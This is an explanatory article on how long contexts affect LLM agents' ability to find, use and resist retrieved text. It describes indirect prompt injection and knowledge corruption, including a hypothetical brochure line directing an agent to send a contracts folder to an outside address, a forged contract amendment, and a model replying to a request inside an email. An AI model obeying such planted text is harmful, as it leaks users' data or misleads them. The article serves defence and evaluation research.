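# How context length affects LLM agents' use of retrieved evidence and resistance to embedded manipulation

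## How an agent reads retrieved documents, and three ways it can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it piece by piece. An LLM agent combines an LLM with tools, such as document search or an email account, so that it can look things up and carry out tasks for a user. Much of this work is reading documents that other people wrote. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists peer review, résumé screening, code review and processing company email among current uses of LLMs, and mentions that the AI association AAAI has launched an LLM-based review system.

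An agent that answers from documents has to find the relevant passage, use it correctly, and resist any text that someone planted there to mislead it. Each of these tasks may get harder as the documents get longer, though not necessarily at the same rate or for the same reasons. A short email is a few hundred tokens (the units in which models read text), while a folder of contracts can be hundreds of thousands.

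### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, but the ratio depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on its current tokenizer and about 750,000 on its older ones. The same text can therefore take up roughly a third more tokens on one Claude model than on another.

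A model's context is everything it reads before its next output, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds more than the documents, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message, tool results, tool definitions, and the model's own output and reasoning. Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. These figures are limits on input, and researchers have to separately measure a model's effective context length, which is the longest input on which it still performs well.

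Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent for the notice period in a supplier contract. The model cannot open a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop that gets the file to it:

1. The application sends the model the manager's question and a list of available tools.
2. The model outputs a structured request, here a search of the contracts folder.
3. The application runs the search.
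4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's output and the search results.
5. The model either requests another tool, which restarts the cycle at step 2, or answers.

The resulting sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool results is the agent's trajectory. Step 4 is why context length matters so much for agents, because the manager's question stays one line long while the text around it grows with every call. Retrieved passages can also arrive without a tool call. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant passages from a database and gives them to the model before it starts its answer. The agent uses the same loop to read and to act, since a request to send an email has the same form as a request to search a folder.

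### One sequence and no barrier

When the model starts its answer, the developer's instructions, the manager's question and the folder's contents are a single sequence of tokens. Software joins them using a format such as the one OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a special marker, followed by a header naming its role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), a marker for the start of the content, the content and an end marker. Search results use the same format, with the tool's name in the header. OpenAI also specifies that when instructions conflict, the system role takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool, in that order.

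A model has to learn that ranking. OpenAI trains models on tasks in which instructions of different trust levels conflict, and reports that the training makes them more robust to attacks in tool outputs. The markers are just more tokens in the sequence, so they block nothing by themselves, and their effect depends on what the model learned to do with them.

Attention is how one token influences another. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises it layer by layer. At each layer, these models weigh the earlier tokens and use information from them, in proportion to those weights, to update the current token's numbers (the formula comes in the section on finding a passage). The last token's numbers then determine which token comes next. If the agent answers correctly, some of the weight has gone to the words of the notice clause. But the model weighs every earlier token, so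 a sentence in a retrieved brochure can influence the answer through the same mechanism as the manager's question. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to trace an output back to the passages behind it. The paper reports that the raw weights are noisy because only a few tokens in an influential passage have informative weights, and averaging these with the rest dilutes the signal.

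Other kinds of software have barriers between data and instructions. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that modern processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable, and that database engineers developed protections against SQL injection, an attack that hides commands in a data field. LLMs have no formal equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

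An agent can wrongly act on a request in a retrieved document even when no attacker is involved. Zverev and colleagues set up a simulated email client on the model Phi-3-medium, told the model never to act on requests in emails, and asked it for a summary. The sender of one email, a friendly note about a team event, asked for a prompt confirmation, and the model sent it.

To measure the problem they take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short probe *x*, which is itself a small request, and place the probe first among the data and then among the instructions. The separation score of a model *g* is the average dissimilarity *D* between the two resulting distributions of outputs:

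sep(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

A model that simply concatenated its two inputs would process the same string *s* + *x* + *d* in both cases and score zero. Since nobody can compute the full distributions, the experiments check the output for a word that shows the model answered the probe. In one test, the model must judge the sentiment of a business report, and the probe asks what to call a group of crows. If the output contains "murder", the model answered the probe when it should have analysed it. None of the models in the 2024 study achieved high separation, and the usual remedies, careful prompting and further training, either helped little or made the models less useful.

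Later work suggests why role markers are less effective than one would hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of the text more than its role label. One response, *ASIDE* (2025), builds the distinction between instructions and data into the architecture. It rotates the numerical representation of every data token, marking it as data from the model's first layer onward. Models with this change scored better at separating instructions from data, even without special safety training. The change makes the distinction easier for a model to learn but does not guarantee it the way a database does.

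### Four passages in one folder

Four passages in the manager's contracts folder are relevant to the question. Most of the rest (delivery schedules, invoices, insurance certificates) is padding, meaning irrelevant text.

| Passage | Term | Effect if it prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice clause of the current contract: 90 days | Evidence | The agent answers 90 days |
| The same clause in the contract that the current one replaced: 60 days | Distractor | The agent answers 60 days |
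| A forged amendment that extends the period to 180 days | False evidence | The agent answers 180 days |
| A line in a product brochure, addressed to AI readers, directing them to send the folder to an outside address | Injected instruction | The agent sends the folder, whatever it answers |

The old clause and the forged amendment could both lead to a wrong number, but only the amendment was written to do so. The old clause was once true and is in the folder by accident. The forger could choose the amendment's wording, date and letterhead to change this particular answer. A test that uses only distractors may therefore underestimate how much false evidence can mislead an agent.

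The forged amendment and the line in the brochure are both hostile, but the amendment only makes a claim about the notice period, while the brochure line gives an order and makes no such claim. Wang, Geng and colleagues call the first kind of attack "knowledge corruption" and the second "prompt injection". A defence that perfectly separated instructions from data would stop the brochure line but not the amendment, because the agent is supposed to take its facts from the documents. The same researchers note that PromptLocate, a tool for locating injected instructions, is by design ineffective against knowledge corruption. Some attacks combine the two. Liu and colleagues test planted text, disguised as a message from someone in authority, that both asserts a fact and asks for an outcome.

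An agent working with these passages can fail in three ways. In a failure to find, the current clause never informs the answer, because the search did not return the contract or the model did not pick the clause out of several hundred pages. In a failure to use, the model locates the clause, and may even quote it, but answers wrongly. It might report 90 calendar days although the contract's definitions section counts working days, or compare the clause with the earlier version and choose the earlier one. In a failure to resist, the forged amendment or the brochure line has the effect its author wanted.

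The final answer alone is often not enough to tell which of these failures occurred. An answer of "60 days" is a failure to find if the current clause never reached the model, and a failure to use if the model had located both versions. A correct answer doesn't prove resistance either, since an agent can report 90 days and send the folder away in the same run. A weak model can also look resistant. If it picks up nothing from the middle of a long file, it will miss an injected instruction there as well as the notice clause. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. The more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack. The researchers explained that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them.

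### The attacker and the attack success rate

The attacker in this setting controls some of the retrieved content but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the model. In the example, the attacker could be a supplier with permission to upload files to a shared folder. The hostile text arrives through ordinary channels, such as a web page returned by a search, an email the assistant processes or a document in a company database. Placing an instruction in such content is called indirect prompt injection, as distinct from direct prompt injection, where the malicious text comes from the user.

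Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems that an outsider could steer a model by planting text where the model was likely to retrieve it.

People have since done this outside the laboratory. Wang, Geng and colleagues cite an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that researchers from 14 universities had used white or tiny type to hide requests for favourable reviews in their papers.

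Attackers differ in what they know about a system as well as in what they control. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 37 papers on attacks and found that nine assumed access to the model's internals and 28 did not. *AttnTrace* assumes the strongest attacker in its own tests, one who can inspect the instruction, the whole context and the model's parameters. A supplier with a shared folder would normally see none of these, so the *AttnTrace* results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

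The usual measure of failure to resist is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of manipulated runs in which the attacker achieves the goal:

ASR = manipulated runs in which the attacker's goal comes about ÷ all manipulated runs

The first version of AgentDojo applies this to 629 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Program code checks the outcome, for example whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might also hijack the judge. They also report how often the agent completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, which accounts for attacks that disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. Some of their results count a case as lost if any of several attacks succeeds. This ASR is at least as high as the ASR for any single attack in the set, so the two are not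 comparable.

The outcome an attacker wants can also occur without an attack. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct approved 13% of code changes with no attack present, and approval was the attacker's goal. One attack reached an ASR of 33% on code review and 25% on email summaries, where the rate without an attack was zero. Subtracting the baselines leaves an increase of 20 points on code review and 25 on email summaries, which reverses their order. With 100 synthetic documents per task, however, neither the difference in raw rates nor the difference after subtraction is large enough to mean much. The same problem would arise in the contract example if the forger had written 60 days, because every run misled by the outdated clause would count as a successful forgery.

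The ASR also depends on exposure, meaning whether the manipulated passage entered the agent's context at all. If an agent opens the forged amendment in 40 of 100 runs and answers "180 days" in 20 of those 40, the ASR is 20% over all runs and 50% over the exposed ones. Leaving chance hits aside, the overall rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the success rate among exposed runs. AgentDojo addresses exposure by placing the attacker's text in content that the agent must open to complete the user's task. In a large folder, where the agent chooses what to open, a low ASR may only mean that the search never returned the amendment.

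## What counts as context length, and how much of it a model can use

Developers publish the size of a model's context window. Its effective context length is something researchers measure, on a chosen task and against a chosen threshold:

effective length = largest tested length *L* at which score(*L*) ≥ threshold

A model has a different effective length for every combination of task and threshold, so a figure quoted without them is close to meaningless.

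### Two thresholds and two tasks

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun et al., 2024) tested 17 models on 13 synthetic tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the simplest task, one sentence in a long run of essays gives a "magic number" for a keyword, and the model has to return the number. Harder versions add similar sentences with other keywords. In the remaining tasks, the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through the text, find the most frequent words in a list, or answer a question using one paragraph mixed in with many from other questions.

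The threshold for every model was 85.6%, the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4, which had a 128,000-token window, averaged 87.0% at 64,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% at 128,000, the longest input in the test.

The magic-number question repeats the keyword from the sentence that answers it, so a model can succeed by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) minimizes that overlap. In the contracts folder, a similar test would ask about the notice period when the clause says only that either side may leave the agreement ninety days after writing to the other. *NoLiMa* defines effective length as the longest text on which a model keeps at least 85% of its own score on short texts. GPT-4o had an effective length of 8,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, while Gemini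 1.5 Pro had an effective length of 2,000 and a window of two million.

RULER's estimate of Gemini 1.5 Pro's usable context length is at least 64 times NoLiMa's. The benchmarks' different thresholds do not explain the gap, because Gemini would also pass at every RULER length under NoLiMa's rule, which would require a score of 82.2% with the 4,000-token score as the baseline. Most of the gap must come from the task, unless the two groups tested very different versions of the model (RULER lists its context window as one million tokens).

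The choice of threshold matters more for weaker models. The same recalculation raises the usable length of Llama 3.1 8B from 32,000 tokens to 64,000. LWM, a small model with a one-million-token window, goes from under 4,000 to 16,000 because it starts at only 82.3% and declines slowly as length grows. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a folder needs a fixed threshold, because a model that is equally bad at every length would pass a relative one. The relative threshold is better for studying the effect of length itself.

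### Long-context scores in 2026

The models in both studies are long out of date. Newer scores come from tests that differ in task as well as in length. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* is an independent test of reasoning over long documents, such as company reports and legal texts. *LongHarness* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models on AA-LCR and two other tests. One used the longest inputs in LongBench v2, cut to fit a 256,000-token window. The other, OfficeQA Pro, has questions about a collection of Treasury documents totaling about 100 million tokens. No model can read that much at once, so keyword search chose the passages that went into the window.

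In GraphWalks, the model reads a long list of links between the nodes of a network, then either names the nodes that point to a given node (the "parents" task) or traces the links outward from one node (breadth-first search). The website Agentpedia gives GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, used only ProgramBench for long context. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program with its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way.

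| Test | Input length in tokens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Kimi K3 88.7%, Step 5 Preview 88.3%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 86.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 84.0% |
| LongBench v2, longest inputs | Cut to fit 256,000 | Gemini 3.8 Flash 70.4%, Kimi K3 68.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.8% |
| OfficeQA Pro V1 | 256,000-token window, filled from about 100 million | Kimi K3 23.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6% |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 256,000 | Mythos 5 91.1, Opus 4.8 85.9 |
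| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 1 million | Mythos 5 79.4, Opus 4.8 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Mythos 5 97.5 |
| ProgramBench | Varies, up to 1 million | Fable 5.1 87.6% |

The best models now do well with contexts of up to about 100,000 tokens. The top three scores on AA-LCR are too close to rank because the test has only 100 questions. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 69.3%, but the firm has since revised the test, so that score is only roughly comparable with current ones.

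GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores (84.0%, 64.8%, 19.6%) don't establish that performance declines with length, because the questions differ and, on OfficeQA Pro, much of the evidence may never have reached the model. When Huang and colleagues let a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, search the collection for itself, its score rose from 15.8% to between 45% and 60%, depending on the search software. In the terms of the contract example, many of the original errors were failures to find the evidence, which happened before the model read anything.

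GraphWalks is better evidence about length, because the task stays the same while the list grows. Between 256,000 and one million tokens, Mythos 5's score on breadth-first search fell 12 points, to 87% of its score on the shorter input, and Opus 4.8's fell 18 points, to 79%. By NoLiMa's 85% rule, with 256,000 tokens as a generous baseline, Mythos 5 has an effective length of at least a million tokens and Opus 4.8 does not. By RULER's fixed threshold of 85.6%, both models pass at 256,000 tokens and fail at a million.

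Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding, but reports one average score over episodes of many lengths, so the score doesn't show whether performance declines in the longest ones.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 512,000 tokens. The models were close to perfect on recall, where the answer is a fact in the text, but varied widely on state tracking, where they had to work out a result from a long series of changes. In one state-tracking task, balls sit under cups and the text describes one swap after another. The models often did no better than a naive baseline on this task, and sometimes did worse. The gap between recall and state tracking is large, but small differences between models mean little because each of the twelve datasets contributed only 50 samples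 and the models ran at medium reasoning effort.

For the newer GPT-6.2 models, Artificial Analysis reports accuracy scores of 98.9% for Sol and 96.7% for Astra on long, fragmented medical records. The firm scores completeness separately, so an accurate response can still leave out information.

### What else changes when an input grows

Adding tokens always means adding some particular kind of text. The contracts folder could grow in at least five ways:

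- more padding, such as invoices and delivery schedules
- more distractors, such as notice clauses from other suppliers' contracts
- more evidence to combine, if the manager wants to know which of many suppliers has the longest notice period
- more distance between the manager's question and the clause that answers it
- more agent steps, if the agent opens files one by one and every result stays in the context

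Suppose the folder starts at 8,000 tokens. It contains the current contract, with a notice clause of about 80 tokens, and the contract it replaced, with the outdated clause. A tester could reach 128,000 tokens by adding 120,000 tokens of invoices and schedules, or by adding the 8,000-token folders of fifteen other suppliers, each with one current and one outdated notice clause. The manager's question about the original supplier stays the same.

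| | Original folder | Padding added | Fifteen suppliers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 8,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Clauses that answer the question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Notice clauses that do not | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Evidence as a share of the text | 1% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Chance of picking the right notice clause at random | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 |
| Main type of text | Contracts | Invoices and schedules | Contracts |
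| Suppliers the model must tell apart | 1 | 1 | 16 |

"Accuracy at 128,000 tokens" could describe either of the larger folders. The position of the new text matters too. When the question comes last, adding all the new text after the clause keeps the clause near the start of the context but farther from the question. Adding it all before the clause keeps the clause close to the question but farther from the system prompt.

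The task also changes with the question. If the manager asks which of the sixteen suppliers has the longest notice period, the model needs all sixteen current clauses to answer. A model that reads each clause correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all sixteen right only 85% of the time. On a graph of accuracy against tokens, that drop would look like an effect of length.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the input at about 128,000 tokens and varied other features of the task. The model had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of random words. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of cases. Its score fell to 1% when they scattered eight decoys through the list, each made of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. It scored 98% when the decoys were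 clustered around the target. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% when they used shorter words, which raised the word count from about 26,000 to 60,000 without adding tokens.

Models in these experiments failed mostly because they ran out of output tokens, so some of the collapse reflects a cap on reasoning. The effect was much weaker in word lists from real documents, where scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49%. A contracts folder is more like those documents than like random letters. Still, token count alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

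The effect of context length is also harder to interpret when the context grows through agent steps, because the agent writes part of the added text itself. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents were made to keep working until their contexts reached set sizes, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

### Whether a million-token window means a million usable tokens

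A model can use all of a million-token window only if a million tokens of documents fit, the model can find a fact anywhere in them, and it can work with all of them together. People often assume all three when they treat the size of the window as the amount of text a model can use.

A million tokens of documents do not fit in a million-token window, because the window must also hold the rest of the context. Yen and colleagues prepared inputs of a million tokens but did not run the models on them, because they wanted to leave room for reasoning. They also measured length with the Llama 3 tokenizer, and 512,000 Llama 3 tokens were often more than 600,000 tokens in a commercial model's own tokenizer. At that ratio, a million Llama 3 tokens would be about 1.17 million, which exceeds the window even with no room left for output.

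There is fairly good evidence that models can find a fact almost anywhere in a very long input. Recall was close to perfect at 512,000 tokens in LEAPS, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the GraphWalks parents task at a million. But these tests rely heavily on literal matches. In GraphWalks, for example, a node has the same name in the question and in the list. NoLiMa showed that the effective length of earlier models was much shorter without such matches, so it is much safer to assume that a model will find a clause that uses the manager's own words than one that doesn't.

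The claim fails when a task requires working with all of the input at once. In the cups task, a single missed swap can make the answer wrong, and models that recalled facts almost perfectly from inputs of the same length could not keep track of the swaps. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, and an agent that could write a short script might do much better. But a script needs input in a regular format, and a folder of contracts, amendments and letters rarely has one. In tasks such as predicting a player's next move from past games, strong models improved as more examples were added, up to moderate lengths, and then got worse.

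Developers also advertise token figures larger than the context window. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 can stay focused across millions of tokens on a long task, and does better work when it can consult its own notes. Its window is one million tokens, so once material has dropped out of the window, the model can use it only through its notes or by looking it up again.

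## Finding the relevant passage in a long input

A model can miss the notice clause in a contract even when the search has returned the right contract, because its attention is divided among all the tokens in the context.

### How attention divides its weight

Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, which work side by side. A head turns the current token's numbers into a list known as a query. It turns every token it can read into two more lists, a key and a value. Then it makes three calculations:

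score(*j*) = query · key(*j*) ÷ √*m*

weight(*j*) = e^score(*j*) ÷ [e^score(1) + e^score(2) + … + e^score(*n*)]

output = weight(1) × value(1) + … + weight(*n*) × value(*n*)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The query has *m* entries, and the head reads *n* tokens. The second line is the softmax function. Its weights are positive and add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

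A simplified case with one head shows what happens as the input grows. Let *k* evidence tokens score *d* points higher than the other *n* − *k* tokens, which all have the same score. The evidence then receives this share of the attention:

share = *k*·e^*d* ÷ (*k*·e^*d* + *n* − *k*)

If a 50-token clause has an advantage of 5 points, each of its tokens counts as much as 148 ordinary ones, and the whole clause counts as much as about 7,400. Its share of the total weight is large in a short document but shrinks to very little as the document gets longer.

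| Tokens in the input | Clause's share when *d* = 5 | *d* needed for a 65% share |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 65% | 5.0 |
| 32,000 | 19% | 7.1 |
| 128,000 | 5.5% | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 10.5 |

*d* has to rise by about 3.5 to keep the share at 65% as the input grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The increase is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the competing tokens grow (127,950 ÷ 3,950, or about 32), so each doubling of a long input adds about 0.7.

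Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this. If scores stay within a fixed range, the weight on every token must shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. They also measured the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores in two of Google's Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, but reached 14.8 and 32.7 in some heads. An average head could therefore supply an advantage of little more than 5, while the sharpest heads can supply far more. A head with an advantage of 8 would still give the clause 54% of its attention at 128,000 tokens.

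The one-head case is much simpler than a real model. Even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, have around a thousand heads in about 30 layers. One good head may be enough to pick up the clause, and later layers can build on its output. The case also treats *d* as fixed, although a model might learn to sharpen its attention on longer inputs.

In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained a small model with a learnable multiplier on its attention scores, using a separate value for each input size up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values increased roughly with the logarithm of the input size, which is the rate required under the one-head formula. Standard models have no such multiplier. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that heads need different amounts of sharpening, so a single setting for all of them is not enough.

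A standard model that learns to focus its attention sharply may also fail to do so on inputs larger than those it was trained on. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out further with each doubling of the number of items.

### The heads that do the finding

Only a small fraction of attention heads seem to do most of the retrieval. Researchers identify these retrieval heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests, such as RULER's magic-number task, in which the hidden fact is the needle. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that a head's retrieval score is the proportion of the needle's tokens that the head picks out while the model copies the answer. Heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads.

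Researchers test whether these heads matter by disabling them. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random five-character passphrase in passages from old books and found that between 4% and 9% of heads in four open models regularly attended to it. When he disabled the 87 retrieval heads in one model, OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy fell from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

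Those tests used inputs of at most 8,192 tokens. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) extends the method to much longer inputs with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. Disabling heads identified on inputs of about 8,000 tokens cut text retrieval accuracy to 9.1% on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. The model evidently relies on many of the same heads at both lengths.

Retrieval heads also matter when a text contains many needles. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count the needles. Disabling retrieval heads shifted the count by 54.5% of the true number in a Qwen model and 24.7% in a Gemma model. Disabling random heads in the same layers shifted it by 4% and 6%, respectively.

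Retrieval heads depend on position encoding, the way a model represents each token's position. Most open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Pairs that rotate quickly distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slower pairs can distinguish positions over long distances. When Bayram set the 32 slowest of the 128 entries in the retrieval heads to zero, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, but it fell only to 98% when he chose 32 at random. The effect went in the same direction in all five models he tested this way.

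This is good evidence that finding a passage depends on the slow part of the position signal, but it doesn't establish the usual claim about position encoding, that the signal fails in long inputs. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) describe one version of that claim, which they call positional aliasing, in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Two distant positions can produce such similar scores that an attention head fails to distinguish them. The paper defines this mathematically but leaves open how often it happens.

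### Testing dilution by changing the attention

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) test dilution most directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and a query and output the code number of the document that answers the query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000, or roughly 45,000 to a million tokens. The position count restarted at the beginning of each document, so every document was equally far from the query by that count, which rules out distance as an explanation.

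They then took a layer where the model selects its answer and measured how much of that layer's attention output came from the correct document. The table gives results for MS MARCO, a set of web search queries.

| Documents in the input | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct document's part of the attention output | 91% | 74% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| BlockSearch accuracy | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
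| BlockSearch accuracy with a shortlist | 96.0% | 74.5% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 18.8% |
| Conventional search model | 95.5% | 75.2% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had largely replaced material from the correct one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the correct document first for 33% of queries, but the combined scores of all heads ranked it first for only 6%.

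The intervention kept only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores partway through the model's calculations and excluded the rest from later layers. This removed most of the competing documents and restored most of the lost accuracy.

The conventional search model in the last row of the table compares the query with one document at a time, so it has no dilution, yet its accuracy also fell to 20.2%. The collection contained many documents chosen for their similarity to the right one, and larger inputs included more of them. These similar documents probably caused most of the decline on MS MARCO. The evidence for dilution is much stronger on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. With 10,000 documents, the search model still scored 79.5%, while plain BlockSearch scored 0.5%. The shortlist raised BlockSearch to 78.5%.

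Gollapudi and colleagues also ran Google's Gemini-3-flash, without special training, on the MS MARCO collections, and its score fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. The conventional search model did only slightly better, so this drop, too, is weak evidence that Gemini suffers from dilution.

Sharpening the attention also helps, provided the model is trained with it. Gollapudi and colleagues trained another version of BlockSearch with Nakanishi's method, which multiplies scores by the logarithm of the input size. With 10,000 documents, this version reached about 17% on MS MARCO and 56.8% on HotpotQA. The correct document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the layer they examined, up from 0.18%. A passage can evidently influence the answer with a far smaller share than the 65% in the worked example.

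Sharpening a finished model has been less successful. In *The First Drop of Ink*, a study of distractors discussed below, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) slightly sharpened the attention of Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it, and accuracy fell for every mixture of documents they tried. Switching a trained model to Nakanishi's method improved its predictions on long text but made them worse on short text. When he made the switch for the last eighth of training instead, the model did almost as well as one that had used the method throughout.

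These results fit the idea that models perform poorly on long inputs partly because they were trained on too few of them. Nakanishi notes that training compute and memory grow with the square of the input length, which limits the lengths developers can use. BlockSearch worked up to about ten times its training length and then collapsed. MSA-4B, which had much more long-context training, scored 16.0% on MS MARCO with 10,000 documents, against 0.2% for plain BlockSearch. But MSA-4B is about seven times larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on different proportions of long text.

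A more radical option is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that with an alternative function, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, attention need not spread out as the input grows.

### Why lookalike passages do more damage than padding

In the one-head case, all the competing tokens had the same low score. Invoices in the contracts folder might also have about equally low scores, but the outdated notice clause probably scores about as high as the current one because their wording is nearly the same.

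Ghaffari and colleagues model finding the relevant passage as a contest between the evidence and the highest-scoring distractor. If each distractor's score is a random draw with about a 1 in 740 chance of being high enough to displace the evidence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4% with 31 distractors and 74% with 1,000. If scores follow a normal distribution, the advantage the evidence needs grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of distractors. The difficulty depends on the number of serious competitors, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens.

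Real scores are unlikely to be independent random draws, because similar clauses will tend to score high together. Still, the prediction that lookalike passages matter most agrees with their experiments. In one, GPT-4o had to find a fact hidden in text from a novel, along with decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing, and its accuracy fell as the text grew. In a separate test of three models at a fixed length, decoys in the same format as the evidence did more damage than any other kind.

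*The First Drop of Ink* measured how the damage from distractors depends on their proportion. Each input contained a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages returned by a keyword search for the question, and a language model checked that they did not contain the answer. The remaining text was either a few repeated sentences about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues shuffled everything and varied the proportion of hard distractors from 0% to 100%, with 200 questions in each condition.

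The table shows accuracy at 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with repeated sentences as the filler.

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% | 10% | 100% | Part of the total loss in the first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
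| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every distractor did equal damage, the last column would be 10%. To find out why the first ones matter so much, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence scored 7 to 10 points above the repeated filler but only 2 to 3 points above the hard distractors. On average, one distractor token therefore gets as much attention as about 340 filler tokens.

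Putting similar numbers into the one-head formula gives the same steep initial drop. In this example, a 125-token passage sits among 128,000 other tokens and has an advantage of 8 over filler and 2.5 over distractors. The passage receives 74% of the attention when the other tokens are all filler, 10% when a tenth of them are distractors, and about 1% when all of them are distractors. The first tenth removes most of the passage's attention, so adding more distractors can reduce it by only a few more percentage points.

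The pattern is weaker in Qwen3-Next, the strongest model. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, its score fell 4 points when the first tenth of the distractors was added and another 14 when the rest were added. The paper's description of a sharp drop followed by a plateau fits the smaller models better. With 200 questions per condition, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

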